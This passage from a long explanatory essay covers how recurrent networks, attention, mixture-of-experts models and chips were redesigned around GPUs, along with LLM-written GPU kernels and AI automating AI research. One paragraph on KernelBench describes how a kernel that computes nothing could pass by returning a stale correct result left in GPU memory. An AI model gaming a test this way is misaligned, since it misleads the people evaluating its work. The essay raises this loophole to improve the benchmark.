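| 16 | 0.06 times |
| 256 | 0.22 times |
| 4,096 | 2.9 times |
| 65,536 | 42 times |

Translation research in 2017 usually worked with single sentences, and on texts that short the scan would have made training slower. It became useful as texts grew longer. The largest speedup in complete networks, which also spend time on other operations, was about ninefold.

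Computer scientists had a general parallel method for scans by 1980. In 1990 Guy Blelloch described which recurrences it can handle, and the LSTM, introduced in 1997, is not one of them.

The LSTM's memory update has the right form, with the forget gate as a_t, but the gates and the new content depend on the previous output through nonlinear functions. If a step is tanh(w × h + x), two steps make tanh(w × tanh(w × h + x_1) + x_2), which no single step of the original form can match for every h. Each merger makes the formula longer, so merging saves no work.

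Even a linear update can require too much computation. If every number in a state of n numbers depends on all n previous ones, a_t is an n × n matrix. Applying it to the state takes n² multiplications, but merging two steps multiplies two such matrices, which takes n³. Martin and Cundy therefore let each number depend only on its own previous value. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a compromise in which numbers mix within small blocks, and the computation grows with the cube of the block size.

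Martin and Cundy also built an LSTM that the scan could handle. Its gates depended on a simple linear summary of earlier tokens instead of the previous output. On a memory test, it trained 5 to 10 times as fast as NVIDIA's LSTM kernel. In about ten hours, it learned to recall the first item of a sequence more than a million steps long.

### Mamba

The best-known networks built on linear updates are the Mamba models, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. They are state space models, a name from control engineering. Mamba computes a_t and b_t from the current token, so a network can learn to keep its state through unimportant words and overwrite it at important ones. The state stays the same size as the text grows, while a Transformer needs more and more memory because it stores keys and values for every token it has read.

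Mamba-2 (2024) changed the method to suit the chips better. At each step it shrinks the whole state of a layer's head by one factor, which lets a program replace most of the scan with matrix multiplications on Tensor Cores. In that form it works much like attention without the softmax, taking dot products between pairs of tokens and multiplying them by a factor that decreases with distance. Lahoti, Li and colleagues, including Gu and Dao, write in *Mamba-3* (2026) that this change traded some expressive power for faster training, and that Mamba-2 did worse than the first Mamba when both had the same resources for generating text.

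One loss shows up in the simple task of deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network could do this by keeping a single number and flipping its sign each time it reads a one. Mamba-2 cannot flip the sign because it multiplies its state by a factor between 0 and 1. Mamba-3 can rotate pairs of numbers in the state, and half a turn reverses the sign of both. Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

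Mamba-3 also uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle until data arrived from memory while a model generates text. It does up to four times as many FLOPs per token as Mamba-2 in a similar time. With 1.5 billion weights, its best version averaged 2.2 percentage points higher than a Transformer and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2 on a set of language tests.

Models of that size are small by 2026 standards. In larger models, developers including NVIDIA and Tencent have combined such layers with ordinary attention layers. A fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long document, but a few attention layers let the model look details up.

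### xLSTM

Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors, has helped redesign it as xLSTM, which has two kinds of cell. The sLSTM still works step by step, but the mLSTM computes its gates from the current token alone, so it can train in parallel.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, used only the mLSTM. They trained 380 xLSTM networks and 292 Transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion weights, on up to 2 trillion tokens of text. At every level of compute they tested, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10²² FLOPs, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer. The largest networks were more than 300 times the size of the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the poor scaling of the old LSTM does not extend to recurrent networks in general.

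When Beck and colleagues compared the best networks for each computing budget, an xLSTM and a Transformer of the same size had about the same loss. The xLSTM leads because it uses less arithmetic to relate tokens to one another, so the same budget allows a larger network. This saving grows with the length of the text, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length.

This makes the choice of baseline important. The Transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design, with ordinary attention and no mixture-of-experts layers. xLSTM would save less against a Transformer with more efficient attention. Beck and colleagues also compared training by the number of FLOPs, not by how fast a GPU performs them, and three of the five work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM. Still, 672 runs with the same training recipe are much stronger evidence than one favourable result at one size.

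### Newton's method for nonlinear networks

Apple's researchers kept the curved functions and changed the algorithm. Their *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treats all the states of a sequence as unknowns in one large system of equations and solves it by Newton's method. The program guesses every state at once, replaces each curve with its tangent at the guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan. It then repeats the process with the solution as its next guess.

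Starting from 0, the update h_t = 1 + 0.1 × h_(t−1)² gives 1.12701 for the eighth state when computed step by step. If the program instead guesses 1 for every state, the tangent at that guess is 1.1 + 0.2 × (h − 1), and a scan with this straight line gives 1.12500. Drawing new tangents at the improved guesses and scanning again gives 1.12701. In Apple's networks three repetitions were always enough. For 4,096 tokens that means three scans of about 12 rounds each, or about 36 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. The method can need as many repetitions as there are steps, which would make it useless, so anyone with a new kind of network has to check how quickly it converges.

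Danieli and colleagues report speedups of up to 665 times over plain step-by-step processing. With part of the work in ordinary PyTorch, their version of the LSTM ran at half the speed of Mamba on sequences of 512 tokens. After they put the whole procedure into a single kernel, it ran 1.5 times as fast as Mamba.

They then trained four models of about 7 billion weights on the same text. The GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can work out what a word such as "it" refers to. The last column shows how often separate single-layer networks correctly identified an odd number of ones.

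| Model | Perplexity | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Odd or even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 69.8% | 65.2% | 51% |
| LSTM, adapted | 9.16 | 62.5% | 57.7% | 100% |
| GRU, adapted | 9.19 | 65.9% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 63.0% | 61.5% | 53% |

The adapted LSTM predicted text better than the Transformer but scored lower on both language tests. The comparison slightly favours the recurrent networks, because they had two components from Mamba that the Transformer lacked. Still, it shows that networks with nonlinear recurrence can train at this size and perform similarly to the others.

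The adaptation changed the network itself. Newton's method has to merge the slopes of successive steps, and with full matrices this again takes on the order of n³ operations. Danieli and colleagues therefore removed the connections between different numbers in the state. In effect, they split one LSTM with thousands of interacting memory cells into thousands of tiny LSTMs that work separately, and later layers combine their outputs.

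### FlashAttention

Attention already ran in parallel, but the usual program for it moved too much data. It computed a score for every pair of tokens, wrote the table of scores to memory, read it back for the softmax, wrote the resulting proportions to memory, and read those back to average the values. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each table has 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and data of that size crosses the memory connection four times. The queries, keys, values and results of one attention head with vectors of length 128 total only 8.4 megabytes. The program performed about 63 FLOPs per byte moved, which would limit a Rubin GPU to about 35 per cent of its peak speed.

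Tri Dao and colleagues avoided most of this traffic in 2022 with FlashAttention. It splits the table into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and finishes each block there, so the full table never exists. Softmax divides by a total over the whole row, which is not available until the program has processed every block, so FlashAttention keeps running totals and corrects them as it goes.

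Suppose a row has scores 0 and 2 in its first block, with values 10 and 20. To avoid huge exponentials, the program subtracts the largest score so far, 2. The weights are e⁻² = 0.135 and 1, so the total weight is 1.135 and the weighted sum is 21.35. The next block has one score, 3, with value 40. The largest score is now 3, so the program multiplies both earlier totals by e⁻¹, or 0.368, and adds the new entry with weight 1. The total weight becomes 1.418 and the weighted sum 47.86, and dividing the sum by the weight gives 33.8. An ordinary softmax over all three scores gives the same answer.

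During training, FlashAttention recomputes the attention scores in the backward pass instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic but still takes less time overall. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, it runs two to three times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. Other researchers had tried to reduce the computation by approximating attention, but their methods lost much of their appeal once FlashAttention made the exact calculation fast enough to compete. Mamba and its relatives also had to compete with a Transformer faster than the 2017 original.

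The kernel needs a new design for each generation of chips. According to *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100, but its units for computing exponentials are no faster. On each H100 multiprocessor, the matrix products for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys take 2,048 clock cycles and the exponentials take 1,024, so the exponentials can run in the background. On the B200 both take 1,024 cycles, so any delay in one holds up the other.

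FlashAttention-4 works on two blocks of queries in turn, so that one is in the matrix units while the other is in the softmax. It also computes some of the exponentials on ordinary multiply-and-add circuits. It splits the exponent of 2^x into a whole number, which only changes a few bits in the stored result, and a fraction f, for which it uses

2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³.

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.4141, compared with the true value of 1.4142. After rounding to 16 bits, the results are about as accurate as the hardware's. A third change is to correct the running totals only when the largest score has risen a lot.

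The new kernel reached 1,613 teraflops, 71 per cent of the B200's peak, and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuDNN library. According to the team's blog post on *FlashAttention-4*, NVIDIA has since added many of the same techniques to cuDNN, and its latest version performs similarly. By October 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah had gained another 7.3 per cent on average, mainly by removing more of the corrections (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, 2026).

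### Mixture of experts as a communication problem

A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large network in each layer with many small ones, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert handles every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them per token. Training it takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, needs ten times as much.

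This saves arithmetic but makes the remaining arithmetic harder for the chips to do efficiently. An ordinary layer multiplies all tokens by the same matrix. With experts, each matrix gets on average only 8 of every 256 tokens, and some get many more than others. A Rubin GPU needs about 180 tokens per matrix to stay busy, so the program has to process roughly 5,800 tokens at once. It also needs kernels that can run hundreds of small multiplications of different sizes simultaneously.

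The experts do not fit on one GPU, so every layer has to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and then collect the results. Zhao and colleagues calculate the theoretical limit this puts on the speed of generating text. They assume that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts. Each copy consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take 1 byte apiece on the way out and 2 on the way back. Moving these roughly 6 million bytes takes 121 microseconds over a connection of 50 gigabytes per second. With two groups of tokens taking turns, each layer takes twice as long, so 61 layers need at least 14.8 milliseconds and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second, however fast the GPUs compute. Over the 900-gigabyte-per-second links inside NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second.

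Kernels can hide some of this delay by computing while data is in transit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's next generation of models, describes a kernel that divides the experts into small groups. While computing one group, it receives tokens for the next and sends out results from the previous one. The kernel ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good kernels that do these jobs separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast when few tokens were being processed, as often happens in reinforcement learning.

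The same report gives a rule for how fast the links between chips have to be. It is the roofline rule, applied to those links instead of memory. If a token is a vector of h numbers and an expert is d numbers wide, each token an expert processes takes 6hd FLOPs and moves 3h bytes, or 2d FLOPs per byte. In the largest V4 model, this comes to 6,144 FLOPs per byte, so a Rubin GPU computing at its 16-bit peak would need about 650 gigabytes per second. Links faster than that bring little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to use the space for something else.

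### DeepSeek and restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under US export rules. Within a server of eight GPUs, the connections between H800s run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for H100s. Zhao and colleagues say that this hardware shaped several design decisions.

DeepSeek avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across GPUs during training, because the GPUs would then have had to combine partial results in every layer. It put different layers on different GPUs instead. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the team had to cut memory use carefully to make this possible. DeepSeek also wrote communication kernels that let the GPUs transfer data while computing. These kernels took up to 20 of each GPU's multiprocessors, which could then do no other work.

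DeepSeek also changed the model to reduce traffic between servers. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, requiring eight transfers over the slow network between them. DeepSeek split the 256 experts into eight groups of 32, one per server, and limited the router to experts from at most four groups for each token. The network then carries at most four copies of a token, and the faster connections inside each server distribute them. Because of this limit, the router cannot always pick the eight experts it scores highest.

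It is less clear how much of this the export rules caused. The limit on groups reduces traffic between servers, which would also have helped with unrestricted H100s, since their servers commonly use the same network cards. Avoiding split multiplications is the clearest response to the restricted chip. Other well-known features of V3 would help on any GPU. For example, V3 compresses the stored keys and values to 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for the large Llama model, which eases a memory shortage that every developer faces. The rules had a more direct effect on the number of GPUs. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

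V4 dropped the limit on groups after DeepSeek reorganised how the work is divided among chips. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. DeepSeek tested the new expert kernel on NVIDIA GPUs and on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but at first published only the NVIDIA code.

According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June 2026 to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a finished model and takes far less computing than the original training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote at the time that Chinese chips ran trained models well but struggled with training.

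On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main kernel libraries. The relationship that Shan and Patel (2026) describe in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* fits Bresnahan's model of two inventors. Huawei had chips but no leading laboratory to prove that they worked, and DeepSeek had models but could not buy enough computing power. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

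By the end of 2026, DeepSeek's models ran on Chinese chips in daily use, but training a new one on them from scratch was still a plan. Li (2026) describes the next model as the crucial test in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, a report based on unnamed industry sources.

### What the redesigned methods gave up

FlashAttention and DeepSeek's expert kernel leave a model's results the same apart from rounding. Attention over long texts needed better programs, and large mixtures of experts needed both better programs and faster links, but neither idea had to change.

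The recurrent networks came back in a different form. In Mamba and the mLSTM, the previous output no longer controls the gates, and in Apple's LSTM, the numbers in the state no longer influence one another within a layer. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines (2026)* takes the same approach to another old design, the neural Turing machine, which reads and writes a separate memory. The new version restricts how the machine finds and updates entries so that a parallel scan can do both.

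Whether these losses matter depends on the task. Apple's LSTM can track whether a count is odd or even, which Mamba-2 cannot, but Mamba-2 predicts ordinary text better. None of these experiments includes a 7-billion-weight LSTM with all its original connections, because merging full matrices still takes too much computation. xLSTM's success therefore cannot show whether the 1997 LSTM lost on merit.

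The Transformer has been moving in the opposite direction, away from its original attraction of relating every word directly to every other. For texts of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4 merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries and keeps separate entries only for the most recent tokens. In some layers, each token then uses only a selection of the merged entries. This cuts the stored context to 10 per cent of the previous version's and the arithmetic per token to 27 per cent.

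## Chips built for current models, and the software that other methods would need, 2022 to 2026

While researchers redesigned their methods around existing hardware, chip makers were adapting new chips to the Transformer. The most widely used change was to do calculations with shorter numbers. NVIDIA's GPUs could already multiply 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers in 2018, and NVIDIA added circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2022 and 4-bit ones in 2024. Some start-ups designed chips only for Transformers, or for a single trained model.

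### Numbers of eight bits and four

A computer stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a mantissa that gives its digits. One common 8-bit format has 1 bit for the sign, 4 for the exponent and 3 for the mantissa, so its values between 1 and 2 are an eighth apart. A 4-bit format with 1 mantissa bit can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

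Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplying circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. The same memory connection also carries more of these numbers per second. According to NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit matrices twice as fast as 16-bit matrices, and 4-bit matrices four to six times as fast as 16-bit matrices.

A 4-bit format has so few values that it would be useless without scaling. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, each block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares an 8-bit scale. Suppose a block contains 0.60, 0.30, −0.12 and 0.03. Dividing by a scale of 0.1 gives 6, 3, −1.2 and 0.3, which round to the nearest available values, 6, 3, −1 and 0.5. Multiplying by the scale then gives 0.60, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05. A rival format, MXFP4, allows only powers of two as scales. The smallest one that fits here is 0.125, which gives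 0.50, 0.25, −0.125 and 0, so the largest number is a sixth too small and the smallest is lost.

Training a model in 4 bits is harder than running a finished one, because rounding errors in the same direction add up over many thousands of updates. To prevent this, NVIDIA rounds the error signals at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 about 80% of the time and 3 about 20% of the time, so the average stays 2.2. Unusually large numbers also force a scale so coarse that the numbers near them round to zero. To spread the large values out, the program replaces groups of numbers with their scaled sums and differences, which turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). Doing this to both inputs of a matrix multiplication leaves the product unchanged.

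With these techniques, NVIDIA trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version trained using a method based on one DeepSeek had published. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher at the end. On a difficult knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model scored 62.62. On programming, they scored 56.7 and 59.5 per cent, a difference NVIDIA suspects is due to noise.

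NVIDIA kept 16 per cent of the linear layers in 16 bits, mostly those near the end of the network, because training broke down when every layer used 4 bits. The matrix products inside attention also stayed at higher precision. These exceptions limit the speedup. If linear layers took 70 per cent of the time in a 16-bit run, and 84 per cent of that work ran four times as fast, the whole run would be only 1.8 times as fast.

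NVIDIA built these circuits at least a year before anyone published a 4-bit training run of this length. It could afford to because people who only wanted to run trained models would buy the chips anyway. Bresnahan found the same pattern in office automation, where a product pays for itself in one use and other people then find a second use.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) has since narrowed the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training by combining techniques from several laboratories. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active per token, was trained on a trillion tokens. Its final loss was about 0.8 per cent above that of a 16-bit version, compared with about 1.2 per cent for NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. But an 8-billion-weight model still broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits, although a similar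 recipe had worked on small models.

They also found that short tests can mislead, because the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and weaker ones often looked better at first. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 3 billion active weights on 150 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about eight days on one Rubin GPU running at its 16-bit peak. Anyone testing whether an unusual network tolerates 4-bit training will probably need several runs of that size.

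### Chips for one design or one model

In 2024 Etched, an American start-up, announced Sohu, a chip that could run only Transformers. The company wrote that if some other design replaced them, "our chips will be useless". It argued that a GPU uses only a small share of its transistors for matrix multiplication. An H100 has 528 Tensor Cores, each with 512 multiply-and-add circuits. At 10,000 transistors per circuit, these use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3 per cent. Etched said that most of a GPU's area is used to make it flexible, but this exaggerates what specialising can save, because much of that area stores and moves data, which a Transformer needs too.

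The commercial argument for Sohu, Etched's Transformer chip, was better. A company that spends $10 billion on running models would save $100 million from a 1 per cent improvement, enough to pay for a chip project, which Etched estimated at $50 million to $100 million. Etched also expected the hardware lottery to protect its investment, because a rival method would have to run faster on GPUs than Transformers did on Sohu.

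The company then switched to chips that support a variety of model designs, and in July 2026 the trading firm Jane Street installed the first rack, according to Deutscher's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* quotes the company as saying that its systems already run "non-transformer designs". In Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), the company claims that large mixture-of-experts models use more than 80 per cent of the chips' peak speed, but it gives no speed for any named model. In Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026), Jane Street says it is pleased with the early results, but it also led the funding round announced there.

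Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, made a much more specialized chip. Its HC1 has the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into the transistors, so it never has to fetch them from memory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. A Rubin GPU has to read 16 gigabytes of 16-bit weights for each token, so the roofline rule limits it to about 1,400 tokens per second for one user. With weights in NVFP4, the limit would be about 4,900.

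Bajic, who runs Taalas, admits that HC1's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes the model's answers somewhat worse. The model was also more than 18 months old when the chip appeared. A new model needs a new chip, but only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas says it can finish a new version in about two months. The next chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, so it would need 80 of these chips, each with its own custom layers. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to use its chips beside ordinary GPUs.

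Other designs fetch weights faster without fixing them permanently in the chip. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras leaves it whole, which makes room for a very large amount of fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that runs on these chips and writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. NVIDIA reportedly paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, and announced its own Groq chip in March.

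Analogue and brain-inspired chips differ even more from GPUs. Analogue chips, like ANNA in 1991, add up electric currents instead of digits. In brain-inspired chips, a circuit typically stays idle until it receives a signal, which saves power when most of the network is inactive. Dense matrix products keep nearly every circuit busy, which is close to the worst case for these chips, so they would need a different kind of network to show their advantage. Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both at Google DeepMind, write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that alternatives to matrix multiplication remain far from the mainstream partly because hardware without users gets no support.

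### A guess that has to last seven years

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how far ahead designers have to guess even when they work fast. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to November 2025. The figures are compatible because ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) starts the nine months at the first detailed description of the circuits, after the team had settled on a concept.

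The wait continued after tape-out. OpenAI published test results in August 2026 and planned to start using the chip by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production late in 2027. If those chips are used for four years, the people who chose the design in 2024 had to guess what models would need in 2031. The Transformer appeared in 2017, seven years before they started.

A simple calculation shows what the wait costs. Suppose a general chip is worth 1 per year for four years. A specialised chip is worth A per year, but becomes worthless once something replaces the method it runs. If the method has a probability p of surviving each year, a specialised chip that takes three years to build is the better investment when

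A × (p⁴ + p⁵ + p⁶ + p⁷) > 4.

For a chip that is available immediately, the powers run from p to p⁴. The table gives the smallest advantage A that justifies specialising.

| Chance of replacement per year | Three-year wait | No wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 34 times | 4.3 times |

In 2024 Etched claimed that Sohu was ten times as fast as NVIDIA's next chip. If that was true, a Transformer-only chip was a sensible investment even if the Transformer had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each year. Individual models go out of date much faster than the Transformer has, perhaps at the rate in the last row. A chip for one model therefore makes sense only if its maker can produce it almost immediately, which is why Taalas worked so hard on changing only two layers.

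The calculation leaves out gradual change, which may be the greater risk. Yazdanbakhsh warned in 2025 that new attention mechanisms or longer texts could soon make hardware built for the Transformers of 2020 obsolete. Etched's change of plan fits this warning. Transformers still dominated, but by 2026 developers were mixing them with other kinds of layers.

OpenAI chose a general design for a similar reason. Reading prompts needs arithmetic and writing answers needs memory bandwidth, and the balance between them keeps changing as people use models differently. OpenAI therefore put both on one chip rather than buy a fixed number of specialised chips for each job. Jalapeño does 13.4 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and moves 15.4 terabytes per second, so it reaches full speed at 870 FLOPs per byte, against about 1,600 for Rubin. It also handles small matrices better than chips with very large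 grids, such as Google's TPUs. But Jalapeño is not meant for training, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA.

OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated power from the Jalapeño chip as from NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three open-weight models. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but the numbers came from OpenAI. They consider Blackwell the wrong comparison because Jalapeño uses the same newer kind of memory as NVIDIA's Rubin. They still put Jalapeño ahead of Rubin's July results per megawatt and about level with them per dollar. They also point out that the test used single questions, which are easier to serve than an AI agent's long sessions.

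A mistaken guess is expensive. Etched announced $800 million of funding in June 2026 and, by Deutscher's account, another $1 billion over the next two months. Taalas spent only $30 million on its first product, using 24 people and an older manufacturing process. Chip design is getting faster. OpenAI halved the usual development time, according to Roach (2026) in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, and credits its own models with some of the speed. But AI can do little to shorten the four years over which a finished chip has to earn back its cost.

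### Kernels written by language models

Software can be changed more quickly than chips. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write GPU kernels. In each of its 250 tasks, the model is given a PyTorch program and must write a kernel that produces the same results faster. *STARK* (2025) describes three levels of these tasks: single operations such as a matrix multiplication, short sequences of operations, and complete networks, including the LSTM.

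The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks, according to the summary in *AutoSci* (2026). On sequences of operations, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch in 36 per cent of cases at the first attempt and in 72 per cent after ten rounds of feedback. The models rarely used Tensor Cores, which do most of a modern GPU's arithmetic.

These scores can be too high. KernelBench accepted numerical errors of up to 0.01 and timed each kernel over only ten runs. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the limit to 0.0001 and used 128 timed runs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites work that tested more varied inputs and found that correctness on single operations had been overestimated by 31 per cent. The same work warned that the right answer might still be in the GPU's memory when the new kernel runs. A kernel that computed nothing and returned that memory would look correct and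 extremely fast.

The choice of baseline matters as much. PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time and writes each result to memory, but it also has a free compiler that merges operations automatically. A kernel that is slower than the compiler's code is of little use. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that kernels written by language models rarely outperform the compiler's code when arithmetic is the bottleneck. When memory is the bottleneck, the models could beat PyTorch's normal mode, an easier target, by merging operations.

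Companies have reported better results on their own systems. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. It made one matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of training time. The gain is small, but Google's engineers already had a strong incentive to tune the original code.

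OpenAI's coding system, Codex, helped the team get three open-weight models running well on its Jalapeño chip within two months, although none had been in the original plan. On selected parts of gpt-oss, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts. Shan and colleagues report that some of the chip's kernels are about 3,000 lines long. They add that OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's compressed form of attention until the benchmark required one, and that Codex then wrote it without help from the kernel engineers.

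A month earlier, *KernelBench-Verified* had concluded that language models had not yet shown at scale that they could reason about hardware well enough for such work. OpenAI's kernels are good evidence that its newest models can. But the human baseline was probably weak, because engineers had had the chip for about three months, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs have had years of tuning.

OpenAI also designed Jalapeño with this software in mind. The chip runs fast only if programs request data from memory at the right moment, and arranging this is tedious for people. OpenAI left that work to Codex, so the design would have been much less attractive a few years earlier. The chip's value depends on having AI to write its kernels, as well as on its memory.

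### What a method without kernels would gain

A researcher reviving capsule networks in 2026 could use a language model to write the kernel that capsule networks lacked in 2019, then check its output against the slow version built from standard operations. The researcher would no longer need a specialist to write the kernel, or a framework developer willing to support an idea with few users.

A better kernel can only remove waste. It does not change the arithmetic intensity of a matrix-vector product, which is about 1, so a Rubin GPU running one stays below 1 per cent of its peak speed. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, reports that when programs reuse little data, over 74 per cent of the energy used in the memory chips goes to moving data along long internal wires. Shortening those wires requires a different memory chip. A better kernel can also speed up each step of an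 old LSTM, but 3,000 steps still have to run one after another.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg think specialisation is likely to lock in today's methods. Chips favour matrix multiplication, methods based on it succeed, and companies then build even more specialised chips for those methods. They want chip makers to add flexibility to the designs that are already winning, as NVIDIA did when it opened its graphics chips to other programs. They also give the opposing argument that one shared kind of hardware lets everyone's improvements accumulate and makes it fairer to compare new ideas. That argument holds for ideas that use matrix multiplication, but an idea that doesn't would start at a disadvantage on every chip.

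Shan and colleagues are more optimistic about software. They think Codex may have ended the protection NVIDIA gets from CUDA, because a company can now bring models to a new chip in weeks. However, the three models that OpenAI moved to Jalapeño are all mixture-of-experts Transformers. Moving them shows that changing chips has become easier, but provides little evidence about changing methods.

NVIDIA's 4-bit experiments are better evidence that current chips can support other methods. The 8-billion-weight model in Agrusa and colleagues' study has 24 Mamba-2 layers and only 4 attention layers, so even the newest number format works with an alternative to attention. But Mamba-2's designers had already rewritten their method as matrix multiplications, giving up some expressive power to do so. A harder test would be to have a language model write kernels for a method that nobody has adapted in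 this way, such as an LSTM with all its original connections, and measure how close the kernels get to the roofline.

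## Whether methods can advance without more hardware, 2024 to 2026

A language model that writes kernels already does part of an AI researcher's job, and in 2026 the laboratories gave AI systems much more of that work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collected the companies' own figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development (R&D) that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

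Better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems can then find still better methods. A laboratory can use new software almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years. Forecasters therefore ask how far this feedback loop could go on existing chips. Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could keep speeding up even if hardware stayed constant.

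OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a day's research. If AI systems reached expert level and took no more compute to run than today's, OpenAI could run enough of them to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues think the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. But these AI researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the human staff had. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that the trend, "given enough compute", points to an AI system that can design its own successor, but that this is not inevitable.

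### Labour and compute in one formula

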